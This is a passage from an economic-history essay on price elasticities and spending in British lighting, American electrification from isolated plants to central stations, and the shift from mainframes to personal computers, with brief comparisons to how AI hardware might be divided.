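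The table is also evidence against a single elasticity for all periods. Tsao and Waide, whose 2010 work Fouquet and Pearson discuss, combined data from six continents and three centuries and proposed that the price and income elasticities of demand for light are close to 1. If so, people would always spend about the same share of their income on light. But in Britain the share more than quadrupled between 1800 and 1850, and by 2000 it had fallen to less than a tenth of its 1850 level.

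### Estimating the elasticities

To separate the effect of prices from that of incomes, Fouquet and Pearson used a vector error-correction model, a statistical method for series that drift over time. It tests whether light use, income and price move together over the long run, and estimates how much use changes with income and with price. They applied it to successive fifty-year windows, moving forward one year at a time from 1715–1765 to 1958–2008. The elasticity for a given year is the average over all the windows that include it. The figure for 1950 therefore draws on data from 1900 to 2000, so the method can date turning points only approximately.

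Fouquet writes price elasticities with a minus sign because people buy less when the price goes up. *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2015) explains that a value of −1.5 means a 10% price rise reduces use by 15%. Plotted on a graph, these negative price elasticities form a U, with the strongest response at the bottom. Income elasticities are positive and form an upside-down U, with the strongest response at the top. Both curves therefore show a response that strengthened and later weakened. The ε in the formulas above is Fouquet's price elasticity without the minus sign, and backfire requires a value below −1 on his scale.

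The price elasticity of demand for lighting was −1.2 in the early nineteenth century, reached −1.7 in the 1860s and weakened to −0.9 by the 1900s. It was −0.4 in the 1940s and −0.6 in the 2000s. The income elasticity rose from 0.5 in the 1800s to 3.3 in the 1880s and 1890s, then fell to 1.0 in the 1950s and 0.3 in the 2000s.

The price elasticity of demand for passenger transport was about −1.5 in the 1870s, weakened past −1 in the early 1920s and was around −0.7 for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Fouquet estimates that income elasticities peaked in the nineteenth century, at about 2.3 for heating, 3.0 for transport and 4.0 for lighting. The lighting figure is a little higher than in the earlier paper.

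These numbers are less precise than they look. For roughly 1850 to 1870, the lighting model gave large negative income elasticities, as if getting richer had made people buy less light. Fouquet and Pearson could not explain these results and left them out, but they kept price elasticities for almost every year. That casts some doubt on the price estimates for the 1860s, which are the strongest in the series. Fouquet and Pearson acknowledge that the elasticities may be artefacts of the method.

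Checking the published price elasticities against the table gives mixed results. Between 1850 and 1900, the price of light fell by a factor of about ten. The elasticities for those decades average about −1.6, so the fall in price would have raised use per head 39-fold even without income growth, but use rose only 20-fold. Between 1750 and 1800, light per head fell slightly while its price dropped by 45%, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of −1.2.

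Estimates over whole centuries are steadier. Assuming that light use would have grown in proportion to income if the price had not changed, the table implies a price elasticity of −1.4 for the nineteenth century and −0.5 for the twentieth. On the same assumption, most of the nineteenth-century response came before 1850, earlier than Fouquet and Pearson's peak. But the figures for that period are extrapolated from London's gas consumption to the whole country, so they may exaggerate early growth if London was ahead of the rest. The weaker response after 1900 is much better established than the date of the peak.

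### How new technologies changed the pattern

As light became cheaper, demand responded more strongly to price, and then less strongly. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that a little light only helps people with household chores, but beyond some threshold it lets them work, study and socialise at night, so a lower price leads to activities that had hardly existed before. Once those activities are part of everyday life, more light adds little and demand saturates. In Britain, light use was fairly flat in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

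Demand for lighting depended on access as well as price. Gas was cheap to burn, but the cost of pipes kept it out of many homes until suppliers introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s. Kerosene lamps needed no pipes, and from the 1860s they gave poorer households much more light. Fouquet finds that new technologies raised demand by bringing poorer consumers fully into the market and by offering richer ones something they valued that the old technology lacked.

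Air travel delayed the fall in the income elasticity of demand for transport to 1 by roughly sixty years. For land transport alone, the elasticity fell to 1 in the 1940s. With air travel included, it stayed around 1.2 from the 1920s to the 1980s and did not fall to 1 until the early twenty-first century. Cars had a weaker effect, probably slowing the elasticity's decline but not raising it.

Spending on transport therefore followed a different path from spending on light. The average price of land travel fell from 63p per passenger-kilometre in 1850 to 5p in 2000, in 2000 money, while the distance travelled rose about 165-fold. Multiplying price by distance gives yearly spending of about £3 billion in 1850, £11 billion in 1900 and £37 billion in 2000. Spending on travel did fall as a share of GDP, from over 8% in the 1920s to 2% at the end of the century. But the later figures count only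 fuel as the cost of driving and leave out the purchase of cars, whose number in Britain rose from 2.2 million in 1950 to 23 million in 2000. This is a serious omission for a question about hardware spending, because the share of income spent on fuel can shrink while sales of the machines boom.

### Partial rebound in modern markets

Modern estimates give little support to a general rule that efficiency raises consumption. A review by Greening and colleagues (2000), cited by Fouquet and Pearson, put the rebound in household lighting at 5 to 20%. Fouquet's 2015 paper gives a range of 10 to 50% for energy services generally at high incomes, so at least half of an efficiency gain becomes a real saving. For American cars, the economists Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender found a rebound of about 21% between 1960 and 2000 and under 6% between 2000 and 2004. These figures are low partly because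 fuel is only one of the costs of owning a car.

These are estimates of direct rebound, the extra use of the service that became cheaper. People also spend the money they save on other things that take energy, and cheaper energy services can make the whole economy grow. Jevons described this kind of effect when he argued that one trade stimulates the others. Such effects could make the full rebound larger, but that possibility is not evidence that the full rebound usually exceeds 100%.

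The better defence of Jevons is that modern studies mostly look at mature services. Robert Ayres, a physicist and economist also cited by Fouquet and Pearson, argued that radical inventions such as the steam engine can cause large rebounds, while small improvements to existing technologies cause smaller ones. Evidence from poorer households fits this defence well. Roy (2000) estimated the rebound for lighting in poor homes in rural India in the 1990s at between 50% and 200%. Electric light was more than a century old by then, but these families still had many uses for light that they could not afford.

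So the age of the device is a poor guide. Compact fluorescent bulbs were newer than filament bulbs and five times as efficient, but they entered British homes that already had plenty of light. Jevons's result applies to the middle of a technology's life, when it is good and cheap enough for people to take up new uses but most of the demand for those uses is still unmet. Savery's pump came too early for that, and British lighting had passed that stage by the early twentieth century. Prices alone would not have revealed the change, because light became about 30 times cheaper in the nineteenth century, when spending on it soared, and 100 times cheaper in the twentieth, when spending fell.

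## Electricity, 1880 to 1940: from private generators to central power stations

As electricity became cheap and common in the United States, most generation moved from customers' own buildings to central power stations. In the 1880s a factory or hotel that wanted electric light often had to buy its own generator. By 1932 about two-thirds of American homes had electricity, but few had a generator.

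### A generator in the basement

Engineers called a private generating plant an isolated plant. It had a boiler, a steam engine and a dynamo, which turned the engine's motion into electric current. The owner could also heat the building with the exhaust steam. *The Electric City* (Platt, 1991) lists self-contained plants that the Western Edison Light Company sold in Chicago from 1882, five years before the Chicago Edison Company built its first central station.

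A central station sold electricity to many customers through wires. Thomas Edison opened one on Pearl Street in New York in 1882 and charged about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy that a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* describes its six 27-ton dynamos, which could power about 7,200 lamps within one square mile. The station made no profit at first. Its low-voltage direct current lost too much energy in the wires to travel far.

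Private generators still produced most American electricity in 1907. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* puts national consumption at 6.0 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 14.3 billion in 1907. Central stations generated 2.5 billion of that in 1902 and 5.9 billion in 1907, according to *Electric Plants in the United States*, a newspaper summary of the 1907 census. Factories, mines and other private producers, including street railways with their own power stations, generated the rest, which was 58% in 1902 and 59% in 1907. The private share may have been higher, because the national total appears to leave out generators in offices and apartment buildings.

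Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reports that factories' own generators powered 64% of their electric motor capacity in 1909 but only 43% in 1919. Devine's figures imply that the capacity of motors running on power the factories generated themselves still grew over that decade, from about 3 million horsepower to nearly 7 million. Its share fell because purchased power grew much faster.

By 1970 utilities generated 93% of the country's electricity. Industry's own plants generated about 4% in 2012, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Industrial onsite electricity concentrated in chemicals, oil, and paper manufacturing* (2014). Most of these plants belonged to firms that also needed heat or steam, which a generator on the premises could supply along with electricity.

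### Why shared power cost less

Alternating current let a power station serve customers farther away. Transformers could raise the voltage to cut losses on long lines, then lower it again near the customer. Utilities could then build fewer, larger stations and equip them with steam turbines, in which steam spins rows of blades instead of pushing a piston. Devine found that turbines cost less per unit of capacity than steam engines and that the saving increased with size. Their high speed also allowed cheaper generators. Turbines became the main type of engine in power stations around 1917.

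Fuel use per kilowatt-hour also fell. Pearl Street burned about 10 lb of coal. With coal of the same quality, the average American station would have needed 6.7 lb in 1902 and 1.5 lb in 1932.

Central power needed steady demand as well as large turbines to be cheap, because a large turbine is expensive to leave idle. Engineers measure how steady demand is by the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. In the invented example below, three customers each use the same amount of electricity per day, but at different hours.

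| Demand in kilowatts | Night (8 hours) | Day (8 hours) | Evening (8 hours) | Average | Peak | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 0 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Homes and theatre | 10 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Ice maker | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| All three together | 90 | 130 | 140 | 120 | 140 | 86% |

The customers need 280 kilowatts of capacity if each has a separate plant, but one station can serve them all with 140. If each kilowatt of plant costs $40 a year in interest and depreciation, sharing cuts the cost of plant from 1.07 cents per kilowatt-hour to 0.53. This saving doesn't require better machines, although the station must spend part of it on wires.

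Sharing generators also halves the hardware needed to supply a given amount of electricity. Total spending on generators therefore rises only if cheaper power or new uses more than double consumption.

Utility managers stressed this advantage. In *The central station and the isolated plant*, Giberson quotes a 1907 article by H. S. Knowlton, which reported that such managers saw private plants as small and badly run, with "wretched load factors". But central stations also had plenty of idle capacity. According to the 1907 census, their engines totalled 4.08 million horsepower, enough to produce about 27 billion kilowatt-hours in a year at full power. They actually produced 22% of that.

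### Insull's prices

Samuel Insull, who had trained under Edison, moved to Chicago in the early 1890s and became the city's largest central-station operator. He understood that two customers who used the same amount of electricity could cost very different amounts to supply, because fuel costs depend on the kilowatt-hours a station produces, while the cost of plant depends on the highest demand it has to meet. He therefore charged a high rate for a customer's first hours of use at peak demand, to pay for the plant, and a lower rate after that. He also offered low prices to large customers, such as street railways, that would keep his generators running.

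The ice maker in the example shows why a station could profit from charging a low price. Without the ice maker, the station's peak is 120 kilowatts. Adding it raises the peak by only 20 kilowatts, because it uses most of its power at night. If fuel costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, supplying the ice maker costs the station 1.23 cents per kilowatt-hour, while running a private plant would cost the ice maker 1.91 cents. Any price between those two leaves both better off, not counting the cost of wires.

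Central stations took in an average of about 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour generated in 1907. Households were still paying 5.6 cents in 1932, after decades of price cuts, so large customers in 1907 must have paid far less than households.

Utilities also had to persuade factories to switch. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. Utilities had the most success with new factories, according to Devine, because few owners wanted to write off a working power plant.

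Platt argues that business decisions, public policy and consumers' preferences produced the utility monopolies, and that the technology did not make them inevitable. The load-factor arithmetic partly supports this. A big station could supply cheap power only if someone had already signed up enough customers who used electricity at different times, and a city that left its market divided among many suppliers might have kept its private plants for longer. But it is hard to see how basement steam engines could have matched the turbines' fuel economy, except where the owner needed the heat.

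### One engine, many motors

As electricity generation moved from factories to central stations, factories installed electric motors. A steam-powered factory usually had one central engine, which turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts ran from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, so a broken shaft could stop a whole room. All the shafting turned from morning to night, however few machines were working, and friction used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

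At first manufacturers replaced only the steam engine. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one electric motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. During the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft, so workers could stop one group while the others ran. The General Electric works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Plumb, Burdict and Barnard, the bolt maker from Carr's account of Niagara, built its factory around the same system.

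The last step was to put a motor on each machine, which Devine calls unit drive. This removed the shafts, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where belts had been, and let in more light. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building.

These changes mattered much more than the energy saved. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel or purchased electricity made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was worth less than 1% of that cost. The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that factories often gained 20 or 30% in output from electric driving, with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker was summarising reports from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so the typical gain may have been smaller, but even 5% would have outweighed the saving on fuel.

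Better factory layouts affect how we read the figures for price and use, because they belong in A, the demand formula's term for everything other than price. Electricity was such a small part of manufacturers' costs that a lower price alone gave them little reason to produce more, and many bought it because they had found a better way to run a factory.

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Multiplied by Devine's totals, those shares come to roughly half a million horsepower of motors in 1899 and 34 million in 1929. Some of this growth came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's peak demand instead of the average demand of a group sharing one motor.

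Factories were willing to own motors that stood idle much of the time because motors were cheap and useful to have nearby. Generators were expensive, and customers gained nothing from having one nearby unless they could use its heat. For electricity to be used cheaply and widely, users therefore needed cheap motors and lamps on their premises, but not a cheap generator. AI could be divided similarly between data centres and personal devices.

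### Forty years to rebuild the factory

Manufacturers first used electric motors around 1883, but the productivity gains did not show up clearly in national figures until after the First World War. Output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose 12% between 1909 and 1919, then 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by about half in the 1920s.

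In 1990, the economist Paul David attributed the delay to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", as quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. An owner with a sound building full of line shafts could save a little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. Larger savings required a new layout and often a new building, which made sense only when the old building wore out or the firm needed to expand.

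Devine's evidence also points to other causes. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan was still calling for a complete redesign of the machines around the motor. Many small firms could not afford a generator and had to wait for a utility to reach them. Engineers also disagreed about the best system. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer found it hard to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing the operating conditions.

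No one collected national figures on unit drive, so Devine uses textbooks, trade debates and the growth of purchased power to date its spread. The timing fits the productivity boom well, but timing alone doesn't show how much of the boom came from motors rather than from other changes in factories during the 1920s. The long delay before the boom is much better established, and it resembles the lag that Crafts found for steam.

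David used the history of electrification to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by 1990. He later defended the parallel in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* against sceptics who thought the two technologies had little in common. However, the parallel concerns productivity, and spending on electricity went ahead before the factories were rebuilt.

### Spending rose as the price fell

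The price of household electricity fell from a little under 17 cents per kilowatt-hour around 1900 to 5.6 cents in 1932 and 3.73 cents in 1941. Household spending on electricity is calculated by multiplying these prices by the Census Bureau's figures for household use. For 1912 and 1929, the table gives only limits on spending, based on the 1900 and 1932 prices. The last column assumes a GDP of about $38 billion in 1912, $105 billion in 1929, $60 billion in 1932 and $129 billion in 1941.

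| Year | Price per kWh | Household use (billion kWh) | Household spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | under 17¢ | 0.9 | under $155m | under 0.4% |
| 1929 | over 5.6¢ | 9.8 | over $547m | over 0.5% |
| 1932 | 5.6¢ | 11.9 | $665m | 1.1% |
| 1941 | 3.73¢ | 26.6 | $991m | 0.8% |

Spending on electricity at least tripled between 1912 and 1929, and at least doubled after inflation. It rose by another half between 1932 and 1941, or about 40% after inflation. Its share of GDP in 1932 is misleadingly high because the Depression had shrunk the economy while households kept using electric light. From 1912 to 1941, a comparison that avoids this problem, the share at least roughly doubled.

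Dividing the growth in electricity use after 1932 by the fall in price overstates the elasticity, at about 2, because incomes were also recovering and the government was subsidising power lines to farms, where the proportion of homes with electricity rose from 11% to 35%. New connections also accounted for much of the earlier growth, since only 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907.

Businesses spent more too. According to census figures, central stations' income from all customers rose from $160 million in 1907 to $274 million in 1912. Total electricity consumption, including electricity from private plants, grew nearly twentyfold between 1902 and 1929.

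### When utilities stopped building

For most of this period, utilities' investment rose along with their customers' spending. Central stations and their equipment had cost a total of $1.1 billion by 1907, twice the 1902 total. That implies utilities added about $110 million of plant a year, or nearly 0.4% of GDP. Capacity more than doubled over those five years, so the cost of plant per horsepower fell by roughly a tenth even as total investment doubled.

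From 1901 to 1932, utilities' generating capacity grew by about 12% a year. From 1932 to 1941 it grew by less than 2.5% a year, although generation grew by more than 8% a year. Over those nine years, generation roughly doubled while capacity rose by only about a quarter.

This is where electricity comes closest to supporting the thesis's claim about spending, since orders for generators slumped while use boomed and prices fell. But the main cause was the Depression. Utilities had built for growth, and generation then fell 14% between 1929 and 1932, leaving them with spare capacity to use up. Demand was far from saturated, and the slump did not end large-scale power-station building. Capacity grew by about 9.5% a year in the 1950s.

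### Insull's collapse and the customers' gains

In the 1920s, financiers gathered utilities under holding companies, which owned shares in other companies and were often controlled by other holding companies. The sixteen largest groups came to control more than three-quarters of American electricity generation. Borrowing at each level let investors control a large amount of equipment with a small investment, but it also multiplied losses.

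Suppose a utility has $100 million of plant, financed half by debt and half by shares. A holding company buys all $50 million of the shares, borrowing half the money. A second holding company buys the first one's $25 million of shares in the same way, so its owners put in $12.5 million. If the plant loses 10% of its value, the debts stay the same, so those owners lose $10 million, or 80% of their stake.

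Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* puts investors' losses at more than $2 billion. Congress passed a law in 1935 to break up the remaining holding companies. The power stations kept running, since plants of that era lasted forty to fifty years and an owner's bankruptcy did not affect how well the turbines worked.

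Even in good years, utilities did not make extraordinary profits. In 1907 their profits and interest payments totaled about $64 million, or 5.8% of the cost of their plant. State commissions regulated rates from that year on, and Kshirsagar argues that selling by the kilowatt-hour at regulated prices kept utilities from claiming a share of what factories gained. General Electric and Westinghouse sold both generators and motors, so they benefited as both the supply and use of electricity grew. Customers benefited more directly from the falling price. In 1941 American households paid about $500 million less for electricity than they would have paid for the same amount at the 1932 price.

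## From mainframes to personal computers, 1950 to 2000

Computing began with large central machines that many people shared, which is the arrangement electricity ended up with. By 2000 most computers stood on desks and belonged to the people or firms that used them. Over those fifty years a calculation became billions of times cheaper, while American spending on computers rose from almost nothing to about 1% of GDP. People who expect AI to move from data centres to phones and laptops usually have this precedent in mind.

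### Why large computers were a bargain

The shared machines were mainframes, which handled accounts, payroll and records for whole organisations. Departments had to share them because they were expensive. When IBM, the leading manufacturer, announced its System/360 family in 1964, prices ran from $133,000 to $5.5 million.

The computer scientist Herbert Grosch had argued in 1953 that sharing was also economical. In a passage reproduced in The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), Grosch reckoned that a multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents. A big computer costing $400 an hour could do a million multiplications in that hour, or 25 for a cent. Grosch suggested a general rule: to make each calculation ten times cheaper, a machine has to be a hundred times faster. If S is a machine's speed and C its cost, then

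C/S ∝ S^(−1/2), so S ∝ C²

This became known as Grosch's law, usually stated as computing power rising with the square of the price. Suppose ten firms can each afford a $100,000 computer. If they pool their money and buy one for $1 million, it will be a hundred times as fast, and each firm's share will equal ten of the small computers.

The engineer Kenneth Knight compared computers from 1944 to 1967 and found a relationship close to Grosch's law. The Shape of Code refitted Knight's data for 1953 to 1961 and also found economies of scale, but the data for individual years did not fit the law well. The data are prices, because nobody has reliable figures for what early computers cost to make. Large machines may have been cheaper to build relative to their speed, or manufacturers may have priced them that way.

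### A processor on one chip

Early processors consisted of thousands of separate components that workers had to connect. In 1958 and 1959 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of semiconductor. A microprocessor is a computer's entire central processor on one chip. Intel developed its first microprocessor for a Japanese calculator company, kept the rights and put it on general sale in 1971. It had 2,300 transistors, while Intel's Pentium 4, released in 2000, had 42 million.

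Designing a chip and equipping a factory to make it are expensive, but each extra copy costs little. Economies of scale therefore came to depend less on the size of a computer and more on how many copies of its processor the manufacturer could sell. The design cost per copy could be much lower for a chip that went into a million small computers than for a processor that went into a few thousand mainframes.

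Minicomputers, such as those made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), appeared before the microprocessor. They were cheap enough for a single laboratory or department to buy, and they improved quickly as manufacturers adopted integrated circuits. The prices below are for basic versions of each machine.

| Machine | Year | Starting price | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1964 | $133,000 | 8 KB |
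| DEC PDP-8 | 1965 | $18,000 | 6 KB |
| Altair 8800, as a kit | 1975 | about $400 | 0.25 KB |
| Apple II | 1977 | $1,298 | 4 KB |
| IBM PC | 1981 | $1,565 | 16 KB |
| Compaq Deskpro 386 | 1986 | $6,499 | 1,024 KB |

After 1975 the price of a good personal computer rose for a while, because buyers wanted machines that could do more. The Altair had switches and lights instead of a keyboard and screen, and the cheapest IBM PC came without a disk drive. But the 1986 Compaq cost about $6 per kilobyte of memory, compared with more than $16,000 per kilobyte for the smallest System/360.

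By the 1980s, researchers no longer found that Grosch's law held across the whole market. *Grosch's law re-revisited* found that it still seemed to hold among computers of similar size, but not between size groups. *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* concluded that it no longer applied to minicomputers. *Economies of scale in computing* found constant returns to scale, meaning that ten small computers provided about as much power for the money as one large one. That removed a reason to share a large machine, but it did not give small ones a cost advantage.

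In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, a column in Computerwoche, Grosch objected that a $5,000 desktop computer could do little real work until its owner added disks, printers and software, and by then it was no longer cheap. He was right that processors were a small part of the bill. Bresnahan and Greenstein's *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996) put all hardware purchases at only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computing centre's budget. But Grosch missed that disks, printers and software would also get cheaper once millions of people were buying the same ones.

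### How the IBM PC became a commodity

IBM normally designed its own processors and software, but it wanted to launch its first personal computer within about a year, so it bought the processor from Intel and licensed the operating system from Microsoft. Microsoft kept the right to sell the operating system to other manufacturers. IBM also published detailed technical manuals so that other companies would make software and expansion cards for the PC.

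The main part of the PC that a rival could not buy was the BIOS (basic input/output system), the software on a chip that starts the machine and lets programs use the keyboard and disks. IBM held the copyright, but copyright protects a program's code and not what the code does, so a competitor could legally write a different program that behaved the same way.

Compaq, a start-up founded in 1982, used two groups of programmers to create its own version of IBM's BIOS. One group studied IBM's code and described exactly what it did. The other, whose members had never seen the code, wrote the new BIOS from that description. Phoenix Technologies used a similar method and began selling its BIOS to other manufacturers in 1984. After that, almost any company could assemble an IBM-compatible PC, or "clone", from parts on the open market.

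IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new line, the PS/2, which used a proprietary connection for expansion cards. Most rivals kept the old connection, and customers who already owned cards that fitted it had little reason to switch.

Competition then pushed prices down. Compaq had sold its computers at a premium, but in 1992 it introduced a cheap range starting at $899. *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* found that PC prices, adjusted for quality, were falling by about 30% a year, with an especially large drop in 1992. Worldwide sales of personal computers grew from roughly 1.4 million in 1981 to more than 130 million in 2000.

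Stavins (1995), in *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry*, found that PC makers' markups and profit ratios fell significantly as competition increased. The study's elasticities are for individual models, so using them to predict total spending on computers would be a mistake. A buyer who thinks a Compaq is too expensive can get a similar machine from Dell, so demand for one model responds much more strongly to its price than demand for computers as a whole does.

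### Intel and Microsoft

Microsoft and Intel escaped the price war. Programs written for Microsoft's operating systems would not run on most others, so a manufacturer that left out Microsoft's software would lose most of its customers. Intel had at first licensed other companies to make its PC processors, partly because IBM wanted a second supplier. It stopped with the 386 processor in 1985, and for several years it was almost the only supplier of that chip.

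In its 1999 financial year, Microsoft's net profit was 39% of revenue. Intel's was 25% and Compaq's was 1.5%. Dell, which sold directly to customers and kept very little inventory, made between 6% and 7%, so an unusually efficient company could still earn a decent profit assembling PCs. At the end of 1999, the stock market valued Microsoft at about $600 billion.

The thesis's claim about profit is therefore only half right for PCs. Profits moved away from the PC brands, but much of the profit went to Intel, which also made hardware. Cheap clones helped Intel because each one needed a processor. This fits Christensen's idea that profits move to whoever controls the part that determines performance, though Microsoft's position depended more on compatibility.

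Customers gained far more than Intel or Microsoft. Brynjolfsson's *Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* estimated that information technology was worth about three times as much to consumers as its cost. Bayoumi and Haacker's *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT* (2002) valued the American gain from falling prices of computers, software and communications equipment between 1985 and 2001 at 5.6% of GDP. It assumed that competition passed all of the savings on to buyers, although Microsoft's margins suggest otherwise. Correcting for this would not change the result much, because Intel and Microsoft together earned about $15 billion in 1999, or 0.15% of American GDP, and some of that came from abroad.

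### How much cheaper computing became

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known estimate of the long fall in computing costs. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers 253 devices, from adding machines to PCs. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He rated each machine by how quickly it did standard tasks, then divided its yearly cost by the work it could do in 2,000 hours. The cost included interest, depreciation and estimated running expenses.

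Nordhaus measured rates of decline logarithmically, so a rate of 45% means prices fall about 36% a year. Compounding the estimates for each decade shows that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of roughly 3 trillion between 1945 and 2006. The paper's headline figure of 7 trillion is larger because it starts from hand calculation in the nineteenth century. From 1950 to 2000, the same rates give a fall by a factor of about 8 billion. Progress was slowest between 1975 and 1985, when the personal computer was getting started, and fastest in the following decade.

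The estimate uses several measures of performance in turn, because the first machines could do little except add and later ones ran spreadsheets and simulations. To check whether switching measures had introduced errors, Nordhaus had a Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

The assumption of 2,000 hours is less realistic. A shared mainframe could run day and night, while a home PC might sit idle for most of the week, so each calculation it did perform cost more. Like the factory motors of the 1920s, PCs were cheap enough that their owners could leave them idle. Even after a hundredfold correction, the price of computation would still be tens of millions of times lower in 2000 than in 1950.

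Use of computing power grew almost as much. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available to Americans per hour worked rose about a trillionfold between the middle of the twentieth century and 2005.

### Prices adjusted for quality

Official statisticians try to measure the price of a whole computer, which is difficult when the product changes every year. They can follow the price of one model while it stays on sale, but this misses the improvements in new models. They usually solve this problem with a hedonic price index. They estimate how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, then work out what a computer with the same features would have cost a year earlier.

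Suppose a typical PC cost $2,000 last year, and one twice as fast cost $3,000. This year's typical PC is as fast as last year's $3,000 model but still costs $2,000, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by a third.

The US government adopted such an index for computers in 1985, using research by economists at IBM. Until then, its national accounts had treated computer prices as if they never changed. Edward Denison, a former head of those accounts, fiercely opposed the new method.

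Official indexes fell much more slowly than Nordhaus's. Between 1969 and 2004 the main government index for computers fell by 23% a year relative to general prices, while Nordhaus's fell by 50 to 58%, depending on the period. One reason is that a computer contains much more than a processor, and disk drives, cases and assembly did not get cheaper as quickly as processing did. In late 2005 the processor accounted for only $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop.

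Even the official figures may overstate the fall in PC prices. Feenstra and Knittel suggest that hedonic indexes may do this because people keep a computer for years while the software they want to run on it changes. A buyer may therefore pay for extra speed that is useful only with future programs.

### Spending rose, stalled and rose again

*Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (Jorgenson 2001) gives yearly figures for American computer output and its quality-adjusted price. The last column of the table shows output divided by Jorgenson's measure of GDP, which is slightly broader than the official one.

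| Year | Computer output | Price index (1996 = 1) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $1.3bn | 179 | 0.16% |
| 1975 | $4.0bn | 31 | 0.22% |
| 1980 | $14.0bn | 10 | 0.47% |
| 1986 | $45.9bn | 4.5 | 0.99% |
| 1989 | $56.9bn | 3.5 | 0.95% |
| 1994 | $57.6bn | 1.8 | 0.77% |
| 1999 | $92.4bn | 0.39 | 0.94% |

By this measure, spending rose about 17-fold between 1965 and 1999, after adjusting for general inflation. The thesis was therefore wrong about spending over these decades as a whole, even though it was right about price by a wide margin.

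The increase was not steady. Computers had already reached 1% of GDP by 1986, and output then stalled. Between 1989 and 1994 the quality-adjusted price halved and spending barely changed, so spending fell by a fifth as a share of GDP. Over the next five years spending rose by 60% as the web gave people new reasons to buy a computer, although someone looking at the figures in 1994 could reasonably have decided that the market was saturated.

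Jorgenson's figures add exports and subtract imports, so they measure U.S. production rather than purchases. By the late 1990s the country was importing more computer equipment than it exported, so purchases were higher than the table shows, and their share of GDP may have passed its 1986 level. That share fell again after 2000.

Some well-known figures make the boom look even larger because they adjust for falling computer prices. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that computers grew from almost none of American businesses' real equipment investment in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996. "Real" means that computers from every year are valued at the prices of one base year. A 1975 computer looks almost worthless at later prices, so the rise in this share mostly reflects growth in computing power rather than in the money buyers paid, which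 is the measure needed to answer a question about spending.

### How strongly buyers responded to price

Jorgenson's figures also give a rough estimate of the price elasticity of demand for computers. Assuming demand would have grown in line with GDP if computer prices had not changed, the elasticity was about 1.4 between 1965 and 1986 and about 1.0 between 1986 and 1999. Using Nordhaus's faster price decline lowers the estimate for 1965 to 1986 only slightly, to 1.3.

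As with steam, both estimates attribute every new use of computers to lower prices, including uses that depended on the invention of the spreadsheet or the web. They also assume that demand grows no faster than income. If the income elasticity were 1.5, the estimate for 1986 to 1999 would fall to about 0.9, although counting imports would raise it again.

Bayoumi and Haacker estimated the elasticity more formally, using data on 41 countries from 1992 to 1999. Their main estimate for computer hardware is 1.3. The estimate is 1.1 for a smaller group of countries with better data, and separate estimates for the United States and France are between 1.5 and 1.8.

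These estimates are less informative about falling computer prices than they seem. For each country, Bayoumi and Haacker took American computer prices and adjusted them for exchange rates. Their main statistical model included a separate effect for each year, to allow for changes that affected every country at once. The fall in American computer prices was one such change, so the yearly effects absorbed it, leaving mostly differences in exchange rates and general inflation. The figure of 1.3 therefore shows how countries responded when computers became cheaper for them than for others, which may differ from their response to decades of technical progress. The separate estimates for the United States and France leave out the yearly effects, so some of the growth they attribute to lower prices probably had other causes.

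The safest reading seems to be that the price elasticity of demand for computers was somewhat above 1 until the mid-1980s and close to 1 afterwards. If so, most of the later growth in spending came from higher incomes and new uses.

### Did PCs replace mainframes?

Mainframes stayed dominant in the computing centres of large organisations throughout the 1980s, although personal computers are commonly said to have made them obsolete. Mainframes' share of American spending on larger computers did fall sharply from 1970 to the mid-1980s, which seems to support the common account, but Bresnahan and Greenstein, who report the fall, left PCs out of the total. The smaller machines were mostly doing new work outside those centres, such as one person's spreadsheets or a small firm's accounts.

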